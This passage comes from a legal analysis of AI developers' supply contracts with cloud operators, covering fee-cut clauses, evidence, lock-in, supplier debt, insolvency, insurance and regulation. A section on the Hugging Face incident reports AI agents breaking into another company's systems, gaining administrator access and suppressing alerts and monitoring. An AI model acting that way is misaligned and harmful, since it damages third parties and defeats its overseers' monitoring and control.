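The negotiating history also matters, because English courts start with a strong presumption that well-advised companies of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. The parties in Makdessi negotiated for six months, with experienced lawyers on both sides. A developer could keep the drafts to show that the operator had won changes to the tiers. It should also avoid internal messages about punishing suppliers. Such messages cannot settle the question in England, where judges infer a clause's purpose mainly from its effect, but an American opponent may obtain them and use them as Genesco tried to use Visa's.

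The contract also needs a fallback in case a court strikes down one tier. It can provide that the other tiers survive and that the developer can claim ordinary damages. Separate clauses for theft, missing safeguards and late notice make it easier for a court to remove one and keep the rest.

### Sole remedies and double recovery

A supplier may insist that a fee cut be the developer's "sole and exclusive remedy". In the invented contract, those words would limit the developer to a cut of at most $50 million, when it might otherwise claim $1 billion. The penalty rule would not help the developer, because it applies only to agreed sums that are too large. A court could still refuse to enforce an unconscionable limit, but developers with experienced lawyers would seldom win that argument.

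New York courts may enforce such a term even if the supplier was grossly negligent. In *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litigation* (2020), the state's highest court held that gross negligence does not override a sole-remedy term in a contract claim, unless the term frees the party in breach from all liability or leaves only nominal damages. A developer could argue that $50 million is nominal beside a $5 billion loss, but a judge might well consider it substantial. The developer should therefore refuse the sole-remedy term or limit it to minor failures.

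A sum that replaces damages looks more like compensation than one added to them. In *United States Fidelity & Guaranty v. Braspetro Oil Services* (2004), the Second Circuit treated liquidated and actual damages as mutually exclusive under New York law. In *Lefemine v. Baron* (1991), Florida's Supreme Court struck down a clause because it let the seller of a house choose between keeping the deposit and claiming actual losses. A developer that wants to keep its damages claim has a stronger case if the fee reduction is a genuine price adjustment or if the contract deducts it from later damages.

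The table shows what the developer would receive after a $40 million cut. In the first case it can recover only its $30 million of response costs, and in the second it can claim its whole $5 billion loss, subject to a $1 billion cap.

| How the contract treats the cut | Only response costs recoverable | Whole loss recoverable up to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The cut is the sole remedy | $40 million | $40 million |
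| The cut reduces later damages | $40 million | $1 billion |
| The cut is separate from damages and the cap | $70 million | $1.04 billion |

The last row is not necessarily double recovery, because the cut could pay for six months of riskier computing while the damages pay for the investigation and lost business. But if the companies included response costs when they estimated the tier, the developer would recover those costs twice. The UK Supreme Court held that the possibility of additional damages did not make Makdessi's price reduction a penalty, but it left open whether the reduction would lower the buyer's own damages. The contract should settle this by listing the losses each cut covers.

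The contract should also state whether a fee cut counts toward the liability cap. A cap on damages would naturally cover liquidated damages but not a price adjustment. A developer that describes the cut as a price adjustment to avoid the penalty rule will have difficulty arguing later that it is damages.

The operator might also argue that even a $50 million cut is excessive if an exclusion of consequential loss means the developer could recover only $30 million in court. The developer could answer that the penalty tests depend on what the breach would cost, not on what the rest of the contract lets it recover, and that the companies agreed on a fixed sum because they had excluded most other claims. It would be safer to state in the contract that the exclusion does not affect the cut or the estimate behind it.

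### Why the government's fee cuts are different

Congress required the Department of Energy's fee cuts, which gives them a legal basis that a private clause lacks. Judges created the penalty rule as a matter of public policy, and a court could hardly hold that public policy forbids what Congress required.

The statute makes the difference, not the buyer's identity. The government was the buyer in *Priebe*, and it still lost because its contract charged for a harmless delay. A federal agency that wrote a similar fee cut into a contract without authority from Congress could face the same objection.

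A developer that copied the department's percentages would therefore have to justify them from its own figures. A contractor that passes a federal fee cut on to its subcontractor could justify the reduction more easily. If the subcontractor's leak cost the contractor $13 million in fees, the contractor could cite that sum as a loss both companies could have expected when they signed.

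## Can a developer enforce its rights against a supplier it depends on?

A developer with an enforceable fee clause still has to discover the breach, prove whose failure allowed it and collect the money. It may have to do this while its next model is training on the same supplier's machines, and a supplier that knows its customer cannot leave has less reason to settle.

### From suspicion to proof

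A developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, and a transfer of that size may not stand out in a data centre that moves far more every day. The company at fault can also be slow to find out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

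A developer that suspects a theft shouldn't wait for its supplier to report it before demanding in writing that the supplier keep the relevant records. Operators routinely delete old logs and reassign machines, so evidence can be lost within a few weeks. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from its opponent. New York's state courts can also penalise careless destruction if the other side shows that the records were relevant, as the state's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation I v. Varig Logistica* (2015).

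Logs from shared systems contain other customers' data, so an operator has a legitimate reason to withhold them. An independent examiner could read the full logs and report only what concerns the developer, but the developer needs an audit right to require one. The developer also needs tools that will analyse an attack. Commercial AI tools blocked the code from the Hugging Face attack because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Hugging Face instead ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own systems to review more than 17,000 actions.

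To claim against the supplier, a developer must show how the thief got in, though it needn't identify the thief. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that each company in an AI supply chain holds only part of the relevant knowledge, often for reasons of commercial confidentiality. Some risks also arise only when several companies' technologies interact. Their paper is mainly about companies that use AI, but a developer that rents machines has the same problem. If a theft needed both the developer's weak password and the operator's missing alarm, neither company's logs might show the thief's whole route.

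Weights could now also leak through the developer's own agents. California alleges that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An operator accused of losing weights could argue that the developer's agents leaked them and that the developer's logs are unreliable. A developer can weaken that argument by keeping a copy of its logs where neither its agents nor the operator's staff can alter them.

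### From proof to payment

A supplier that accepts some blame may offer extra computing instead of cash, because the computing costs the supplier less than it charges customers. A developer that is short of chips may also prefer this. The developer should agree on the type of machine and the delivery date before accepting, or it could receive old machines that other customers don't want to rent.

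If the companies cannot agree, a ban on set-off like the one in CoreWeave's contracts favours the supplier, because the developer has to keep paying during the dispute. New York law partly makes up for this by adding simple interest of 9 per cent a year to most contract awards. Five years' interest on a $1 billion award would be $450 million, unless the contract set a different rate or the liability cap included interest.

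Arbitration keeps the developer's secrets out of public files, but an arbitrator normally has no power over a chip maker or server maker that never agreed to arbitrate. If the claims are heard separately, the developer could lose against its operator because one tribunal blames the chip, and then lose against the chip maker because another blames the operator. A court can more easily hear claims against several companies together, though it may have jurisdiction over only some of them. New York's state courts can seal files, but only after a written finding of good cause.

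Outsiders rarely learn how these disputes end. The developer does not want its customers to know that it lost their data, and the supplier does not want its other customers to ask for the same payment, so both have reason to sign a confidential settlement. Under US securities rules, a listed company generally need not report a damages claim worth less than 10 per cent of its current assets, so a large cloud operator could pay $50 million without disclosing it. The next developer therefore has no earlier settlement to cite when it negotiates.

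### What makes a supplier hard to leave

Under a take-or-pay commitment, a developer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Suppose the invented contract has two years left and the developer cannot terminate it. If the developer moves its work elsewhere, it pays the old operator $2 billion for idle machines and a new operator perhaps another $2 billion. The cap limits its claim for the theft to $1 billion, so the old operator can safely ignore a threat to leave. If the developer could cancel on 90 days' notice, leaving would cost it only about $247 million in fees for unused machines.

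In a shortage, the operator could also rent the idle machines to someone else and be paid twice for them. The rule against recovering avoidable losses may not help the developer, because it applies to damages, and US courts in natural gas disputes have often treated a take-or-pay payment as one of two agreed ways to perform the contract rather than as damages. A developer should therefore ask for a term that credits it with whatever the operator earns from re-renting its machines.

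A developer can copy a training run to another data centre fairly quickly, but finding tens of thousands of equivalent chips in one place at short notice is much harder. Training a model typically requires about 16 bytes of stored data per parameter, so a checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model would be about 16 terabytes. At 100 gigabits a second, copying the checkpoint would take about 21 minutes, and copying ten petabytes of training data would take a little over nine days. If the new operator uses another company's chips, engineers also have to adapt the software and check that the model still trains properly.

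A developer can reduce its dependence before anything goes wrong. It can split its work between two operators, keep encrypted checkpoints with both and stagger the end dates of its commitments. This costs more than a single large order, and each extra copy of the weights needs protecting, but the developer could then move at least its most sensitive work to the other operator.

Some suppliers also invest in their customers. If a cloud operator owned 15 per cent of a developer, a $50 million fee cut would raise the value of its stake by up to $7.5 million, so the cut would deter the operator slightly less. A developer that needs the operator's money for its next funding round has a stronger reason not to press a claim. A developer can also own part of its supplier. CoreWeave agreed in March 2025 to issue $350 million of its shares to OpenAI, so OpenAI would bear a small part of any loss it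 imposed on CoreWeave.

A supplier that trains its own models could benefit if a developer's next model were late, whoever caused the delay. If the developer sued, the supplier could also learn its forecasts and plans, which the developer would have to reveal to prove lost profits. Courts often let only outside lawyers and experts see such documents. A developer that rents from a rival can write the same restriction into its audit and dispute clauses to keep the evidence from the supplier's model-training staff.

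### What a fee cut does to a supplier in debt

Cloud operators often borrow to buy chips and repay the loans from customers' fees. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) changes the terms of a loan to two subsidiaries that relies on a contract with OpenAI. Since February 2026, the borrowers have had to pass this test each month:

(amounts billed or received in the last three months + new equity) ÷ forecast contract cash ≥ 0.85

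Equity here means money the owners put in. The table applies the test to the invented contract, assuming that the lenders forecast the normal bill of $250 million a quarter and that a fee cut reduces the amount billed.

| Fee cut | Billed in three months | Ratio | New equity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | 1.00 | None |
| $50 million in one quarter | $200 million | 0.80 | $12.5 million |
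| $50 million spread over six months | $225 million | 0.90 | None |
| $130 million spread over six months | $185 million | 0.74 | $27.5 million |

The largest ordinary cut under the illustrative clause would therefore pass if the developer took it in instalments. The $130 million cut, which is 26 per cent of the half-year's price, would fail even in instalments. Since 28 October 2026, the owners have been able to fill a gap with equity in at most three consecutive months out of every four.

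From October 2027 the borrowers must also keep a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.40. This ratio is usually the cash left after running costs divided by the loan payments due. If the invented operator spent $75 million a quarter on running costs and owed $120 million in loan payments, its ratio would be 1.46. A $25 million cut in that quarter would reduce the ratio to 1.25, so the operator could fail this test while still passing the other.

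After a default, lenders can usually demand early repayment and seize the machines. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) covers a loan of up to $3.1 billion to another subsidiary, whose available cash consists largely of customers' payments. If the lenders demanded early repayment in the loan's second year, the subsidiary would owe an extra 2 per cent, or up to $62 million. But lenders often waive a breach or renegotiate, because specialised servers are worth more with a paying customer than at auction. A fee cut is therefore more likely to start a negotiation with the lenders than to shut down the data centre.

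The banks can also affect what a customer negotiates. Under the first loan, the borrowers may not change an important term of a major contract in a way that is material and adverse to the lenders. Other material changes can require consent from a lead bank, which may not unreasonably withhold it. If the OpenAI contract is one of these major contracts, as seems likely, adding a severity-scaled fee reduction during the contract could require a bank's approval, and so might a settlement that let OpenAI pay less. A developer should therefore negotiate the clause before the supplier borrows against the contract.

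The loan's test compares bills from the first three months with the cash forecast for months 13 to 15, which suggests that OpenAI has about a year to pay. A customer that pays late has more practical leverage than one that pays in advance. But the test counts an unpaid invoice as an amount billed, so withholding payment would first show up as a shortage of cash rather than as a drop in the amount billed.

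### If the supplier becomes insolvent

When a US supplier files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops most lawsuits and collection efforts against it. A developer then needs the court's permission to set off a debt, even if the contract allows set-off. A clause that ends the contract merely because the supplier has become bankrupt is usually unenforceable. The supplier can keep a profitable contract if it cures its defaults and compensates the developer for the resulting losses. It can also reject the contract, leaving the developer with a claim for damages.

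If a supplier becomes insolvent, a developer's claim normally ranks behind those of lenders who hold security over the servers. Suppose the supplier's assets sell for $6 billion and it owes those lenders $5.5 billion. The other creditors share the remaining $500 million. If they are owed $5 billion in total, including $1 billion owed to the developer, the developer receives $100 million, or 10 per cent of its claim.

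If the supplier is in bankruptcy, a price reduction may help the developer more than a damages claim. Bankruptcy courts generally let a customer subtract from its bill an amount that arises from the same transaction, a right called recoupment, without first lifting the stay that bars collection from the bankrupt company. A developer could argue that a fee cut for insecure computing only determines what it owes for that computing. The argument is weaker if the cut relates to an earlier contract or a different data centre.

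A guarantee from the parent company helps if the subsidiary that signed the contract has few assets. CoreWeave assigned part of its March 2025 contract with OpenAI to one of the borrowing subsidiaries. The parent gave a guarantee, but for the lenders' benefit, so OpenAI could not rely on it. OpenAI may still have a claim against the parent, because an assignment does not normally release the original company unless the customer agrees. A developer can avoid this doubt by obtaining its own guarantee from the parent. It can also check whether the parent's lenders would still be paid first.

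### What cyber insurance might pay

Insurance can provide money that an indebted supplier lacks, but the supplier's customers may all have to share one policy. If ten developers each had a valid $1 billion claim after the same break-in and the supplier had $500 million of cover, the insurer would pay them an average of $50 million each. A developer's own cyber policy may pay for investigators and lawyers, but such policies commonly exclude the value of stolen trade secrets.

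Liability policies also often exclude obligations that a company accepted by contract and would not otherwise have had. In 2016 a federal court in Arizona held that an insurer did not have to cover about $1.9 million of card-breach charges, partly because the policyholder, the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's, had agreed by contract to reimburse its payment processor for them. A generous indemnity could therefore fall outside the supplier's insurance, so the developer should ask to see the policy as well as the certificate of insurance.

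War exclusions create another gap in insurance coverage, because a foreign intelligence service is one of the most likely buyers or thieves of frontier weights. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers after NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that the US government blamed on the Russian military. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" did not apply, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in 2024.

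Since March 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required new and renewed standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. A theft of model weights would not normally do that, so it could still be covered. Some policies go further and exclude every cyber operation by a state. Under such a policy, the supplier could lose its cover if a government were shown to have stolen the weights, so neither the supplier nor a developer hoping to be paid would be eager to prove it.

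### When the customer causes the breach

The Hugging Face attack shows that an AI developer can cause a security failure at another company. California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that OpenAI should have kept inside its research environment. News coverage describes OpenAI as an intruder, not a customer that broke a supply contract, so the incident is only analogous to a dispute between a developer and its supplier.

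Hugging Face chose to negotiate. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing for cybersecurity research. He said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long litigation, according to the Russian news report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). In early August he described the talks as good. Jacobs reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request.

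A public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did sue OpenAI in a California court on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that the attack forced it to divert work and resources. It wants an order against unauthorised access to computers, not compensation for Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

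California's own case, filed on 16 November, directly concerns the incident. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks court orders, civil penalties and any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, but the court could count violations differently. The court orders could matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

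OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California has had trouble obtaining evidence too. It subpoenaed OpenAI but says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A small supplier would probably find it even harder to get a large customer's records without a clear contractual right to them.

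Under a California law signed in 2025, a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of its claim. Reed and colleagues note that responsibility for agents and machines normally depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. They think AI autonomy may make that approach increasingly unworkable, because humans can't always predict what an agent will do.

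Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, disagree that unpredictability is an excuse. In negligence law, a defendant need only foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. They argue that once developers know agents sometimes exceed their instructions, an unexpected action is part of the foreseeable risk. Theirs is the stronger argument against a developer that removes safeguards to test an agent's hacking ability, but it is weaker against an ordinary customer that runs a finished product as directed.

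A supply contract should give the developer duties too. The developer could promise to isolate dangerous tests, limit its agents' credentials and monitor them independently. It should also promise to warn the supplier quickly and preserve the agents' records after an escape. If the agents broke into an operator's systems despite adequate defences, the developer should pay for the damage.

If one developer's agents expose a second developer's weights on the same operator's machines, the operator may owe the second developer more than it can recover from the first under that developer's liability cap. The operator then bears the difference. An operator that rents machines for dangerous tests has good reason to ask for a higher cap or to keep those machines physically separate.

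### Terms that the law requires

A law can strengthen a buyer's position by requiring certain contract terms. The European Union did this for banks, insurers and other financial firms in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 30 lists what these firms' technology contracts must contain. If a cloud service supports a critical or important function at a bank, the contract must give the bank most of what it needs to respond to a breach.

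| What the bank needs | What Article 30 requires in the contract |
|---|---|
| Help with the incident | Assistance at no extra cost, or at a price set in advance |
| Evidence | Access, inspection and audit by the bank, its chosen auditor and regulators, with a right to copy relevant documents |
| Proof that the defences work | Security measures, tested contingency plans and cooperation with simulated attacks |
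| A way out | Termination rights and an adequate transition period |
| Its data if the supplier fails | Access, recovery and return in an easily accessible format |
| Compensation | No required liability cap, level of damages or fee cut |

Article 28 also requires that the bank be able to terminate after a significant breach of the law or the contract, or if the supplier shows weaknesses in managing technology risk. A cloud company can't easily treat these terms as one difficult customer's demands, because every bank has to ask for them. If one customer's audit would affect another customer's rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on a different form of assurance.

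Some suppliers also answer directly to regulators. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 technology providers as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft companies. A designated provider that withholds required information or refuses an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The penalty goes to the EU budget rather than to the banks that use the provider. For a company with annual turnover of $100 billion, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million over six months.

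DORA does not protect an AI developer as a buyer. When the developer sells a model to a bank, it is usually the supplier and must accept the terms DORA requires. It may then need matching audit and exit rights from its cloud operator to meet those terms, which gives it a good argument for obtaining them. Reed and colleagues favour regulating more of the AI supply chain and dividing responsibility according to each company's knowledge and control. A version of Article 30 for AI developers would fit that approach, although developers would still have to negotiate the financial terms.

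The main AI laws instead place security duties on developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories set a security goal, track every stored copy of unreleased weights and restrict physical access to the machines that hold them. They also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including stolen weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement. A developer that rents machines cannot do all this without help from the company that operates them, but the code does not set the terms of their contract.

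California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's specific provision on stolen weights covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury, so most commercial thefts would not count as critical safety incidents under it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from the developer, but the law gives the developer no claim against a careless supplier.

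New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much of the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law sets terms for supply contracts. A developer whose operator may take a week to report a break-in would have trouble investigating in time, so it should negotiate a reporting deadline for the operator that is much shorter than its own.
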